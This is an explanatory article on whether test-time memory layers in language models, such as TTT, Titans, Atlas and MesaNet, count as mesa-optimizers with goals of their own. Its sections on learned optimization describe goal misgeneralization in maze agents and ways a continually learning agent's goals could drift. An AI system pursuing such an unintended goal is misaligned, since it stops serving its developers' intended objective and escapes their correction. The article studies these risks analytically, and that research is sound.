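# Do test-time memorization objectives count as goal-directed mesa-objectives?

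## What are a test-time memory and a mesa-objective?

A test-time memory is a part of a neural network whose weights keep changing while the network is in use. Engineers usually train a network once and then freeze its weights. In a network with a test-time memory, most weights stay frozen, but the memory takes a small training step for each piece of input. Each step is meant to lower a number called the loss.

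A mesa-objective is the criterion a trained model uses when the model itself runs an optimization procedure. It may differ from the criterion the developers used to train the model. The concept comes from AI safety research on how AI systems might acquire goals that nobody gave them, while test-time memory comes from work on reducing the computation language models need for long texts. A test-time memory resembles, in form, what worried the safety researchers, which was an optimizer inside a trained model. Whether the resemblance goes beyond form is an open question.

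### The memory

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train it by adjusting its weights until the actual next token tends to get a high probability. Given the text "Nora locked her bicycle behind the library, and after lunch she went back for her ...", a good model should expect "bicycle", which requires it to carry information from the fourth word to the end of the text.

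Self-attention, the standard component for this job, keeps an entry for every earlier token and scans them all at each step, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. Recurrent layers avoid this by compressing everything into a state of fixed size, but they tend to lose information in long texts. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a richer state that is itself a small model, either a linear map or a two-layer network. Each update of the state is a step of training. They called the design test-time training, or TTT, and tried it in language models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

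For every token, the network computes three vectors. The key is the address to write to, the value is the content to write, and the query is the address to read from. When the model reaches "bicycle", the key might stand for something like "the thing Nora locked" and the value for "bicycle". The memory takes in the key and returns a vector, its answer. The memory loss is usually the squared distance between that answer and the value, and one gradient step shifts the memory's weights so that the same key would now yield an answer closer to the value. At the final "her", the network computes a query. If training has gone well, this query resembles the key from "bicycle", the memory returns something close to the stored value, and the layers above turn it into a high probability for the right word. (The English labels are only an aid. Real keys and values are lists of numbers, often with no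 readable meaning, and a model contains many such memories, each with its own keys and values.)

There are two training processes, one inside the other. The inner loop is the series of updates to the memory during a single text. Outer training is the ordinary training that sets all the other weights, including the projections that turn a token into a key, a value and a query. The outer network is everything except the memory's changing weights. Outer training aims at next-token prediction and runs the inner loop as part of the process, so it can adjust the projections according to how the memory's updates affect the final prediction. Sun and colleagues describe this as selecting a task for the memory from a family of possible tasks. The memory's weights return to the same starting point for each new text, so when the model begins an unrelated document, the memory retains nothing about the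 bicycle in Nora's sentence.

In the basic design, the memory loss does not depend on the next token. At "bicycle", it measures the fit between one key and one value, and it would be the same whatever word came next. There are exceptions, such as *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), where the inner loop itself trains on next-token prediction. The outer network also controls both what the memory is given to store and how it updates. In *ParaTTT* (2026), each token produces a decay factor, which fades what the memory already holds, and a learning rate for each of the memory's layers, which sets how strongly the token alters that layer.

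Large commercial models already use closely related memories. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and builds on a layer called Kimi Delta Attention (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Three of every four attention layers in the model are of this type, and each maintains a fixed-size memory that changes with the input (*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*). The layer is attractive for its efficiency. In an earlier experimental model, it cut memory use by up to 75 percent and made output up to six times faster on inputs of a million tokens. Raschka's *Hybrid Attention* describes the same three-to-one ratio in Qwen3-Next, which uses a layer called Gated DeltaNet.

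Neither layer has to look like training at first, because an engineer can write it as a rule for updating a table of numbers, with no loss in it. An older layer, DeltaNet, connects such rules to training. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention in a common notation. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that DeltaNet's rule is the same as a gradient step on the squared error between answer and value.

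### The vocabulary of learned optimization

The term "mesa-optimization" comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is optimized to do (its purpose) from what the system itself optimizes for (its goal, if it has one). A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it contains no procedure that aims at this result. The designer did the searching, by looking through possible tools for one that would hold water. In their view, most image classifiers are like bottle caps, because training searched for weights that give few errors and the finished classifier merely applies them.

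*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly within the system. Because the definition concerns internal structure, good results alone do not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

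Training is itself an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to select a model the base objective. For the model that processes Nora's sentence, the base objective is success at predicting the next token. The model that training selects may also be an optimizer. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" means the opposite of "meta", one level below rather than above), and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose among its possible outputs.

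Two details of the definition matter for memories. First, a mesa-objective is whatever criterion the base optimizer found that happened to produce good performance; the programmers do not specify it directly. Second, "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a subsystem or a small agent inside it. A memory is a subsystem, so strictly speaking the candidate mesa-optimizer is the model that contains the memory.

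Training might produce an optimizer because a model that faces a wide variety of inputs may do better by searching for a good answer than by storing one for every situation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this can happen in next-word prediction as well as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected it mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day, but a good candidate has since been found in a fairly small network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from rewards, without a built-in planner. They found that it stores future moves in particular channels of its internal state. It extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, prunes those that run into obstacles,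 and lets stronger paths suppress conflicting ones. Erasing the stored state of the 59 channels that hold these paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels erased.

The safety concern is that a mesa-objective may agree with the base objective during training but not afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives it one point for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the blue door, or it may steer skilfully to the red objects. In the second case, its ability has carried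 over to the new maze but its objective has not. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

Real agents do make this kind of mistake. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a maze in which a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. They prove that training for the highest average score, if it stops slightly short of the optimum, can produce a mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, as long as layouts that distinguish the two goals are rare enough. In their experiments, standard training on a fixed mix of layouts did produce agents with the wrong goal. However, they say only that such an agent behaves as if it pursued the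 corner. It might be searching for routes to the corner, or it might have learned a habit of turning left and up. Only the search would involve a mesa-objective, and it is hard to tell from behavior alone which the agent is doing.

### Four tests for a memory loss

Von Oswald and colleagues connect the two literatures. At each token, their layer solves for the memory weights that best fit all the keys and values so far, with older ones discounted, rather than taking a single gradient step. In their discussion they relate this to mesa-optimization because training discovers the objectives the layers optimize, though not the optimizers themselves. They therefore claim only half of the original definition, but elsewhere in the paper they call these losses "mesa objectives". The term may remind readers of the red-door maze and lead them to conclude that every such layer has a small goal of its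 own. Whether it does depends on four separate questions.

1. The search test: does the memory's update search among candidates, as an optimizer must?
2. The origin test: did training find the objective, or did engineers write it?
3. The dependence test: does the trained model rely on the memory loss actually going down?
4. The goal test: does the objective work as a goal?

One can argue either way about whether a test-time memory performs search. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, and such algorithms consist of gradient steps. But a fixed formula gives the result of a single step directly, so taking one may be more like writing an entry into a table than comparing plans.

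The origin test divides the memory loss into two parts. Engineers chose the squared error and built in the procedure that reduces it, an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call hard-coded optimization. Outer training set the projections, which determine what key the memory has to match with what value.

A mesa-objective is the objective in active use, so a loss that a model could fail to reduce without harming its predictions would be a poor candidate. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) describes the common interpretation of test-time memory, in which the memory stores pairs of keys and values and the queries retrieve them. If that is right, a model should get worse when its memory fits the pairs less well. Researchers at NVIDIA dispute this interpretation.

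The goal test is stricter than the 2019 vocabulary. Hubinger and colleagues use "goal" for whatever a system optimizes for, so any system that passes the search test already has one. They acknowledge assuming that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The goal test requires goal-directedness, which means that a system chooses outputs because of their expected effect on some outcome, and chooses differently when that effect changes. For example, an agent that aims at red objects should take another corridor when the usual one is blocked. A memory would meet this standard if it made an update or produced an output because doing so would lower the loss later.

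A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Chess programs with a hard-coded tree search do search, and they play badly without it, but engineers wrote the search. The Sokoban network learned its planning procedure during training. The corner-seeking mouse fails in the way the maze example predicts, but it may not search at all.

### Where to look for a misaligned goal

The answer matters in practice because developers increasingly want models that keep learning after release. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* lists the parts of an agent that might change as it learns, which are the model's weights, its context window, memory banks, the software scaffold around the model, and its tools. A companion essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes several ways the agent's goals could change too. An agent might learn on the job from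 tasks that reward bad conduct, revise its aims after reflecting on them, or pick up values from other copies through a shared memory. The essay considers all of these dangers much more severe when the updates are unbounded and impossible to read. A memory made of weights is hard to read, but it cannot drift very far if it starts afresh with every text.

If the memory loss itself were a misaligned goal, every model with such layers would have one, and designers could remedy this by changing the loss, which is written in their own code. If the danger lies in the memory's contents, changing the loss would not help, and safety researchers would need ways to read, filter or erase what a particular text has left behind. If the outer network has a goal, the memory is one of the means by which the model pursues it. Researchers would then have to search the weights set by outer training, including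 the projections that determine what goes into the memory and what comes out. They would not find the goal by inspecting only the memory loss, which is a squared distance between two vectors.

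## What does the memory compute when it fits keys to values?

The squared distance between answer and value measures how well the memory fits one pair. After two pairs that disagree, or after several thousand pairs, what the memory should hold also depends on how many earlier pairs the loss covers, how large a step each update takes, and what else engineers have put into the update rule. A memory that holds a single number is enough to show the effects of these choices.

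### One token, step by step

A token reaches the layer as a vector x. Three matrices, fixed after outer training, turn x into the key k, the value v and the query q. The layer moves the memory's weights a step in the direction in which the memory loss for k and v falls fastest, which is opposite to the gradient. It also reads the memory with q and passes the output to the rest of the network, which combines it with the token's existing representation.

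The layers that Sun and colleagues built update the memory before reading from it, so the memory already contains the current token's key-value pair when the layer applies it to the query. The layer never needs the numerical value of the loss, because the update uses only the gradient and the read uses only the new weights.

The choice of key and value limits what the memory can link. If both come from one token and carry nothing about its neighbors, the memory can only link two views of that token. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) illustrates the problem with the phrase "Hakuna Matata". A model that has seen the phrase once should predict "Matata" after the next "Hakuna", so the memory needs a key from "Hakuna" and a value from "Matata". Many recurrent language models solve this by blending each token with the few before it, and they perform much worse without this blending.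 *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) pairs the previous token's key with the current token's value directly.

### Adding, overwriting and averaging

The simplest memory is a matrix M, whose answer to a key k is the product Mk. With the dot-product loss, −v·Mk, the loss falls as the answer grows in the direction of v. Its gradient with respect to M is −vkᵀ, where vkᵀ is the table of all products between an entry of v and an entry of k. A gradient step of size β therefore gives

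Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + β v kᵀ

The gradient does not depend on the memory M, so the layer makes the same update whatever M already holds, which is the update rule of linear attention. The loss also has no minimum, because a larger output in the right direction always lowers it.

The squared error, ½‖Mk − v‖², has the gradient (Mk − v)kᵀ. A step of size β now gives

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + β (v − Mₜ₋₁k) kᵀ

The bracketed term is the prediction error, the value minus the memory's current output. Widrow and Hoff described this update, the delta rule, in 1960. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) shows that when the key has length 1, the step multiplies the error on the current pair by 1 − β. Setting the step size β to 1 therefore removes the error, and the memory returns exactly v for that key until a later write changes the output.

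Suppose the values are single numbers and the same unit key arrives twice, first with the value 4 and then with the value 10. The memory starts at zero and the step size is 1. Addition stores 4 and then adds 10, so the memory returns 14. The delta rule also stores 4, but then adds only the difference between the new value and the memory's current output, 10 − 4 = 6, so the memory returns 10. Exact least squares minimizes the total squared error on both pairs, (m − 4)² + (m − 10)², so the memory returns m = 7.

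| Rule | Answer after the 4 | Answer after the 10 | Total squared error on both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4 | 14 | 116 |
| Delta rule | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| Exact least squares | 4 | 7 | 18 |

The three procedures produce a sum, an overwrite and an average, and which one is useful depends on the text. If 4 and 10 are items on a bill, the reader needs the sum. If 10 corrects a misprinted 4, the reader needs the overwrite. If they are two measurements of the same length, the reader needs the average. The memory loss doesn't distinguish these cases, so the outer network has to produce keys and values that make the built-in rule useful.

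The additive memory and an empty one both have a total squared error of 116, but the additive memory's dot-product loss has fallen with every write. The sum alone doesn't establish that the objective is dot-product, because Wang and colleagues derive the same sum from squared error. Suppose a layer takes a single gradient step from zero on the total squared error for both pairs. The errors at zero are 4 and 10, so a step of size 1 moves the answer to 14. A step half that size would have reached the best answer, 7. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear memories, a single gradient step from zero over the whole text so far gives exactly linear attention when the step size is suitable.

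Two engineers could write identical code for an additive layer, one with the dot-product loss in mind and the other with squared error. The layers would behave identically on every text, so an observer could not recover a single objective from an additive memory's behavior. The delta rule gives an observer more evidence, because each write depends on the size of the current error.

The example also exaggerates the conflict by using the same key twice. If the two keys were at right angles, all three procedures would return 4 and 10 correctly. Real keys often partly overlap. If the key (1, 0) with the value 4 is followed by the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value 10, least squares can return both values exactly. The delta rule returns 10 for the newer key but 8.56 for the older one, because correcting the newer pair also changed the output for the older key. Addition returns 10 instead of 4 for the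 older key and 12.4 instead of 10 for the newer one. Longer keys leave room for more pairs that don't interfere, but a matrix can never hold more independent pairs than its keys have entries.

### One regression problem, many layers

Wang and colleagues fit these procedures into one framework. They treat each layer as solving a regression problem, which means finding a function that maps given inputs to given targets as closely as possible. To memorize, the layer looks for a function m that makes

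½ Σᵢ γᵢ ‖vᵢ − m(kᵢ)‖²

small, where the sum runs over the pairs so far and γᵢ is the weight of pair i. To retrieve, it applies m to the query. A designer makes three choices: the weights, the class of functions that m may come from, and the algorithm that looks for m.

Linear memories can be ordered by the algorithm they use to fit keys to values. *Depth Memory* (2026) lists delta-rule layers, which take one gradient step per token, DeltaProduct, which takes several, and Preconditioned DeltaNet, which also corrects for the curvature of the loss (how quickly the slope changes in each direction). The original Mesa layer, an ancestor of MesaNet, finds the exact solution. A memory forgets when older key-value pairs are given less and less weight. This change turns a memory that simply adds each pair into the "gated" linear attention of many recent models. Gated DeltaNet is the delta rule with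 a penalty on large memory weights.

The table shows the designs that the rest of this section describes, next to the two simple rules.

| Design | Form of the memory | Pairs in the loss | How the layer reduces the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Matrix | Newest (dot product) | One gradient step |
| DeltaNet | Matrix | Newest | One gradient step |
| TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP | Matrix or two-layer network, plus normalization | Newest | One gradient step, with tokens in groups of 16 |
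| Titans | Network of one or more layers | Newest | Gradient step with momentum and decay |
| Atlas | Network of one or more layers | A window of recent pairs | Muon, a newer optimizer, with decay |
| MesaNet | Matrix | All so far, older ones discounted | Iterative solver, near the exact solution |

Ordinary self-attention fits the framework too. It returns an average of the stored values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. If all keys and queries have length 1, this average exactly solves a regression problem that gives the most weight to pairs near the query and treats m as constant there. Yet self-attention keeps every pair in a list and takes no gradient steps. Describing a layer's output as the solution to a regression problem is therefore poor evidence that the layer runs an optimizer. If such a description were enough for a mesa-objective, every standard language model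 would have thousands of them.

Fitting the past more closely doesn't always improve prediction. Wang and colleagues ran several layers, with no trained weights, on an artificial series of 256 steps whose pattern changes after the first quarter. Linear attention did worst, as the theory predicts for overlapping keys. Exact least squares also kept a high error after the change, because it still gave the old pairs full weight. Self-attention adapted quickly because keys from before the change no longer resembled the queries.

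### TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP

Sun and colleagues' two layers, TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP, use squared error on the newest key-value pair. TTT-Linear's memory is a matrix, and TTT-MLP's is a two-layer network whose hidden layer is four times as wide as its input. Both memories normalize their result and add the input back, which keeps the updates stable. Outer training also sets the memory's starting weights and a rule that gives each token its own step size, up to 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP.

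Updating token by token is slow because each gradient can only be computed after the previous update. Sun and colleagues therefore handle tokens in groups of 16 and compute every gradient in a group from the weights at the group's start. This changes what the memory stores. If a plain matrix memory worked this way and received the 4 and the 10 in the same group, both errors would be relative to zero, and the memory would return 14. If a group boundary fell between them, it would return 10, so whether the layer adds or overwrites would depend on where the two tokens fall.

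Prediction improves a good deal when the groups are small, so that the memory computes its errors from recent weights instead of its starting weights. Sun and colleagues started from a 125-million-parameter model whose memory is equivalent to linear attention and added the features of TTT-Linear one at a time. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actual next token. The starting model scored 15.23. Normalization and the added-back input lowered this to 14.05. Cutting the group from the full 2,048 tokens to 16 gave the largest single gain, lowering perplexity to 12.35. Token-specific step sizes lowered it to 11.99, and a different surrounding architecture lowered it to 11.09.

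The researchers also recorded the memory's loss in a network of the same size. One gradient step lowered the loss on the current token, though never to zero, and the updated weights' advantage over the starting weights grew as the text went on. The inner loop therefore reduces its loss in normal use, but only interventions on the memory can show whether the model's predictions depend on it.

A deeper memory can represent more complicated mappings, but it takes more computation. With equal computation, TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear on short texts and better on long ones. Each layer of a deep memory can also be updated by either adding or overwriting. *ParaTTT* compares the two for the hidden layers. Its additive version keeps every write, including those that later updates have made obsolete, while its delta version erases the obsolete ones.

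### Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) starts from an analogy with human memory, in which surprising events are easier to remember, and measures surprise by the gradient of the memory loss. For a matrix memory and a unit key, the size of this gradient is proportional to the prediction error. In the worked example, the 10 is surprising because the memory returns 4. If the same pair came again after a full delta-rule correction, the surprise would be zero and the memory would not change. "Surprise" here is another word for the error in the delta rule, and nothing else in the layer corresponds to being surprised.

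Titans adds two features to the gradient step. The complete update is

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the memory loss for the current token and θₜ is the step size. The first line is momentum, which carries over a fraction ηₜ of the previous change. The second line includes decay, which removes a fraction αₜ of the memory's contents before the new change is added. The layer computes θₜ, ηₜ and αₜ from the current token, using weights set by outer training. When αₜ is near 1, the layer clears almost the whole memory, and when αₜ is 0, it forgets only through new writes.

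Momentum and decay both move the result away from what the squared error alone would give. In the worked example, with the factor ½ in the loss and a step size of 1, momentum of one half carries over 2 from the initial change of 4. This is added to the correction of 6, so the memory goes from returning 4 to returning 12. Decay of one half without momentum shrinks the old 4 to 2 before the 6 is added, so the memory returns 8. Neither answer fits the newest pair as well as the 10 from the plain delta rule. Anyone who predicts the memory's contents from the paper's loss alone will therefore get them wrong.

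Behrouz and colleagues justify momentum by saying that people remember the whole stretch of time after a surprising moment, including the unsurprising parts. The formula only partly matches this. For a matrix memory, the carried-over term repeats the direction of the earlier write, so it strengthens the surprising key-value pair without directly enlarging the write for the unsurprising token that comes next.

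The features seem to help. The researchers took a model with the new memory and no attention, then removed or simplified one part at a time. The full version had a perplexity of 27.01 and scored 92.68% on a long-context test. The results were 28.98 and 87.12% without momentum, 29.04 and 85.60% without decay, and 28.49 and 85.34% with a matrix in place of the deep memory.

They also tried three ways of connecting the memory to attention. In the first, the network reads from the memory and places the result beside the current segment of text, so that attention can draw on both. The output of attention then goes into the memory, so the outer network filters what the memory stores. In the second, attention and memory run in parallel and a gate combines their outputs. In the third, the memory is a layer below attention. The first design, which uses the memory as extra context, did best on long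 texts, at 97.95%.

The comparisons with rival designs need more caution. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the Titans experiments used one learning rate for all models, which probably favors some of them over others. Google also released no code with the Titans paper, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) had to build their own version for *Titans Revisited*. They found that the original description left out several details, such as whether predictions should come from all segments of a text or only the last.

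Their results support the memory more than the full model. When models filled in hidden words in news articles, their version of Titans reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.0431, compared with 0.0399 without the memory and 0.0420 for a standard model with the same training budget. On film recommendations, the memory raised the model's ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established recommender still did slightly better. Cutting the input into short segments was the main handicap, and longer segments improved the results but required more computing resources. In a forecasting test, the memory alone slightly beat two standard models but fell short of the figures in the original paper. These are small models with low scores, so the gains show that the memory adds something but are weak evidence of how it would perform at scale.

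*On Memory* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for world models, which predict how an environment will change. A Titans-style memory showed no visible benefit when the model predicted ten steps ahead. At the longest horizon, it became competitive on measures of the model's internal representations, but a different recurrent design reconstructed images best at every horizon.

### Atlas

A memory that fits only the newest pair can damage older ones, as the 8.56 in the example with overlapping keys shows. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, respond by including a window of recent tokens in the loss. Their "Omega rule" minimizes

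Σ γᵢ ‖M(kᵢ) − vᵢ‖²

over the last c pairs, where M(kᵢ) is the memory's answer to key kᵢ. The weights γᵢ depend on the input, so the layer can leave a particular token out by giving it a weight near zero. With c = 1 the method is the delta rule. With c equal to the length of the text, it covers everything so far.

Even with a wider window, a gradient step can overwrite the old value instead of averaging it with the new one. Suppose the memory in the worked example holds 4 when the 10 arrives, and the window covers both pairs. The old pair has no error at that point, so a gradient step of size 1, again with the factor ½ in the loss, still moves the answer to 10. A step of size ½ would move it to 7, the average, which minimizes the loss over both pairs. A single step reaches that minimum only if its size suits the curvature of the loss.

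Atlas replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that approximates curvature information. It also gives the memory both the entries of each key and products of those entries. This makes the keys longer without adding projection weights, so a matrix memory can hold more independent key-value pairs. Atlas reports accuracy above 80% at ten million tokens on BABILong, a test that scatters facts through very long documents. Von Oswald and colleagues have the same reservation about learning rates as they do for Titans. They add that some baseline figures come from earlier work that used a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which makes those perplexities hard to compare.

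### MesaNet

MesaNet's loss covers all the pairs so far, with older ones discounted, and adds a penalty on large weights, the regularizer, which keeps the problem well behaved. For a matrix memory, such a problem has an exact solution, and the layer needs only two running totals to find it:

Gₜ = γₜ Gₜ₋₁ + βₜ v kᵀ

Hₜ = γₜ Hₜ₋₁ + βₜ k kᵀ

G is the additive memory with decay, and H records which keys have arrived and how often. The layer's output for a query q is G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where Λ sets the strength of the regularizer. In the worked example without forgetting, G is 4 + 10 = 14 and H is 2, because the key has arrived twice. With regularizer strength λ, the output for that key is 14 / (2 + λ), which approaches 7 as λ approaches zero and is about 4.7 when λ = 1. The regularizer therefore pulls the output toward zero.

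The layer uses conjugate gradient, which solves linear equations by improving an initial guess step by step, instead of computing the inverse directly. The stored totals G and H grow only by addition, and the layer runs the solver only when it reads from memory, to turn the query q into an adjusted query (H + Λ)⁻¹q. If the solver takes no steps, the adjusted query equals the original and the layer becomes gated linear attention, which returns 14. Because MesaNet never rewrites its stored memory with a gradient step, the description of test-time memory as "weights that learn during the text" fits it only loosely, even though MesaNet minimizes its loss more thoroughly than the other designs.

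Von Oswald and colleagues normally run 30 solver steps per query. When they instead stopped once the remaining error was small enough, the average fell to about 9 steps without a loss in quality. Each layer contains several memories in parallel, and in roughly one or two of them the equations become harder to solve as the text grows, so cutting the number of steps equally everywhere hurts predictions late in the text. With the stopping rule, the amount of computation depends on the content of the input, unlike in a layer that always takes one step.

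Solving the regression problem exactly improves predictions slightly. The researchers trained billion-parameter models on the same data with the same surrounding architecture, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Average perplexity over six text collections was 13.79 for MesaNet, 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet and 14.05 for DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet is the fairest comparison because it can also forget. On tests of recalling information from the text, MesaNet scored 41.79% and Gated DeltaNet 39.54%. A standard transformer with full self-attention, which keeps every key-value pair, scored 52.27%.

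### Training or memorization?

Atlas (Behrouz et al.) prefers the name "test time memorization" to "test time training" because the memory stores and retrieves information within one context, while the weights from outer training and the memory's starting state don't change. "Training" suggests a lasting change in what the model can do, but typically no skill carries over to the next text once the memory is cleared.

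An experiment by Di Nepi and colleagues gives the name some support. They trained their version of Titans on 30% of a news collection, then froze everything except the memory, which they kept updating on other articles using its own loss. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly fell with further passes. Reducing the memory's loss did not, on its own, make the model better at its task. The researchers suspect that the frozen projections no longer suited the changed memory, though they also mention limited capacity and interference between entries as possible causes. In normal use, the memory goes through a text only once, with projections that outer training has fitted to it.

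Whether the memory contains an optimizer should not depend on the choice of name. The argument in *Atlas* concerns what remains after the text ends, but the definition of an optimizer concerns what happens while the system runs. For example, a chess program that forgets its analysis after every move has still searched for that move. "Memorization" is also not a neutral name, because the NVIDIA paper *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* disputes that interpretation and describes a broad class of these layers as linear attention with learned components.

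## Is one fitting step a search, or an update to a data structure?

With suitable keys and a step size of 1, a delta-rule step does the same thing as assigning a new value to an array entry. It is also one round of gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an optimizer when it trains a network. Both descriptions are correct, so we can't choose between them from the arithmetic alone. Their 2019 definition of an optimizer is more useful because it has three parts that we can check separately: a space of candidates, a search through that space, and an objective that the system represents explicitly.

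### Checking the definition part by part

The space of candidates is the easiest part of a search to identify here. For a matrix memory whose keys and values have 64 entries each, the candidates are all possible settings of 4,096 numbers. Each setting maps every possible query to an answer, much as a policy maps every situation to an action. The 2019 definition includes policies among the candidates that an optimizer can search over.

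The search is harder to find. A gradient step computes the slope at the memory's current weights and moves them. It doesn't try a second setting, compare the two, or go back if the new one is worse. Ordinary training, the standard example of a search, also consists of such steps, but it counts as a search because it repeats them. Each step starts from the previous step's weights and computes the slope again, so a later step can correct an earlier overshoot. A memory that updates at every token takes 2,048 steps over a text of 2,048 tokens, so it might seem to qualify for the same reason.

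Whether a fitting step counts as a search or as an update to a data structure depends on whether the steps work on a shared problem. In ordinary training, each batch gives a slightly different loss, but all batches come from one collection, and together the steps lower the average loss on it. A delta-rule memory takes each step on the loss of a single new key-value pair. If similar keys keep appearing with similar values, the steps add up to progress on a shared problem. If every key is new, the memory takes one step on each of 2,048 separate problems and never returns to any of them.

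A delta-rule layer computes the prediction error but never the loss itself. Plain gradient descent doesn't need the loss either. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* includes a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². One line computes the objective, but no later line uses the result. The gradient alone determines the next step and when to stop. If this program explicitly represents its objective, so does the delta rule, because the rule's error term is zero exactly when the loss for the current pair is at its minimum.

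An additive memory has a much weaker claim. Because its update ignores what the memory already holds, no quantity in the code measures how well the memory is doing. Its dot-product loss also has no minimum, so there is no best candidate to look for. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, supply a minimum by adding a penalty for moving away from the old weights. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a one-number memory holds 4 and the value 10 arrives with the same unit key. The penalized loss is

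−10m + ½(m − 4)²

and its minimum is at m = 14, the sum that the additive rule stores.

One can describe every gradient step on every loss the same way, as the exact minimum of a linear approximation to the loss plus a penalty on distance. But this description also fits changes that don't involve gradients. If a cash register raises its total from 4 to 14, the new total minimizes an expression of the same form. An objective that anyone can reconstruct afterwards from the size of a change is hardly one that the system represents explicitly.

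The case for calling a fitting step a search is strongest for MesaNet, because its conjugate-gradient solver works on one fixed problem in rounds and checks its progress. Each round computes a direction, a step length, a new estimate and the remaining error. Under the stopping rule von Oswald and colleagues prefer, the solver stops once the remaining error has fallen to a ten-thousandth of its initial size.

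The candidates in this search are adjusted queries, however, and not memory weights. The solver looks for a vector x that satisfies (H + Λ)x = q, which is equivalent to minimizing

½ xᵀ(H + Λ)x − qᵀx

The stored values are in the other running total, G, not in this expression. The layer multiplies G by x after the solver stops. This gives the same output as the best-fitting memory would, but the loop minimizes a different function from the memory loss. Calling the memory loss the objective of MesaNet's search therefore relies on the algebra that connects the two functions.

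### A table whose addresses overlap

The data-structure reading is exactly right in one special case, when the step size is 1 and the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, like (1, 0) and (0, 1). The memory matrix then has one column per key. Writing under the first key replaces the first column and leaves the second unchanged, and reading with the first key returns the first column. This is how an array with two entries behaves, so each write is equivalent to an assignment statement, which few people would call an optimizer. The prediction error appears in the formula because replacing a column by addition means subtracting the old content and adding the new.

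Hubinger and colleagues write that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for every input independently, will never be a mesa-optimizer, presumably because looking up an answer leaves nothing to search for. Their table is a whole model that the base optimizer fills during training, whereas a test-time memory is one part of a model and fills up during use. The remark still applies to the memory taken by itself, because storing pairs as they arrive is no more of a search than looking them up.

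Even if a fitting step only updates a data structure, the model around the memory may still search, and the memory could help it do so. Chess programs, for example, keep tables of positions they have already evaluated, which makes their search faster. Hubinger and colleagues expect something similar in neural networks. They think stored state makes mesa-optimization more likely because a model that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a long computation.

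Real keys also overlap, which breaks the independence that the remark assumes. Suppose the memory holds 4 under (1, 0) and 10 under (0, 1), and the query is (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary table has no entry for this query, but the matrix returns 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.4. The memory therefore generalizes as a fitted model does, but generalizing doesn't require a search. A straight line through two points also gives an answer for every point in between, and a formula is enough to find that line.

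Deep memories such as TTT-MLP resemble a table least, because their weights contain no column that a write could replace. A gradient step in such a memory is a local move that may overshoot or fall short. Even so, *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* proves that many such layers amount to a running sum, although the terms still depend on what the memory held before.

Counting steps doesn't separate a write to memory from an optimization, because the same update can be derived as a single gradient step or as the full solution to an optimization problem. Longhorn, a layer that von Oswald and colleagues compare with their own, is an example. Its derivation defines the new weights as the exact minimum of the squared error on the newest pair plus a penalty for moving away from the old weights. If the memory holds 4, the new value is 10 and the two terms have equal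 weight, the minimum is at 7. A delta-rule step of size ½ also gives 7, because 4 + ½ × 6 = 7. In general, for a unit key, Longhorn's exact solution with weight β on the error is a delta-rule step of size β/(1 + β), though the actual code simplifies this for speed.

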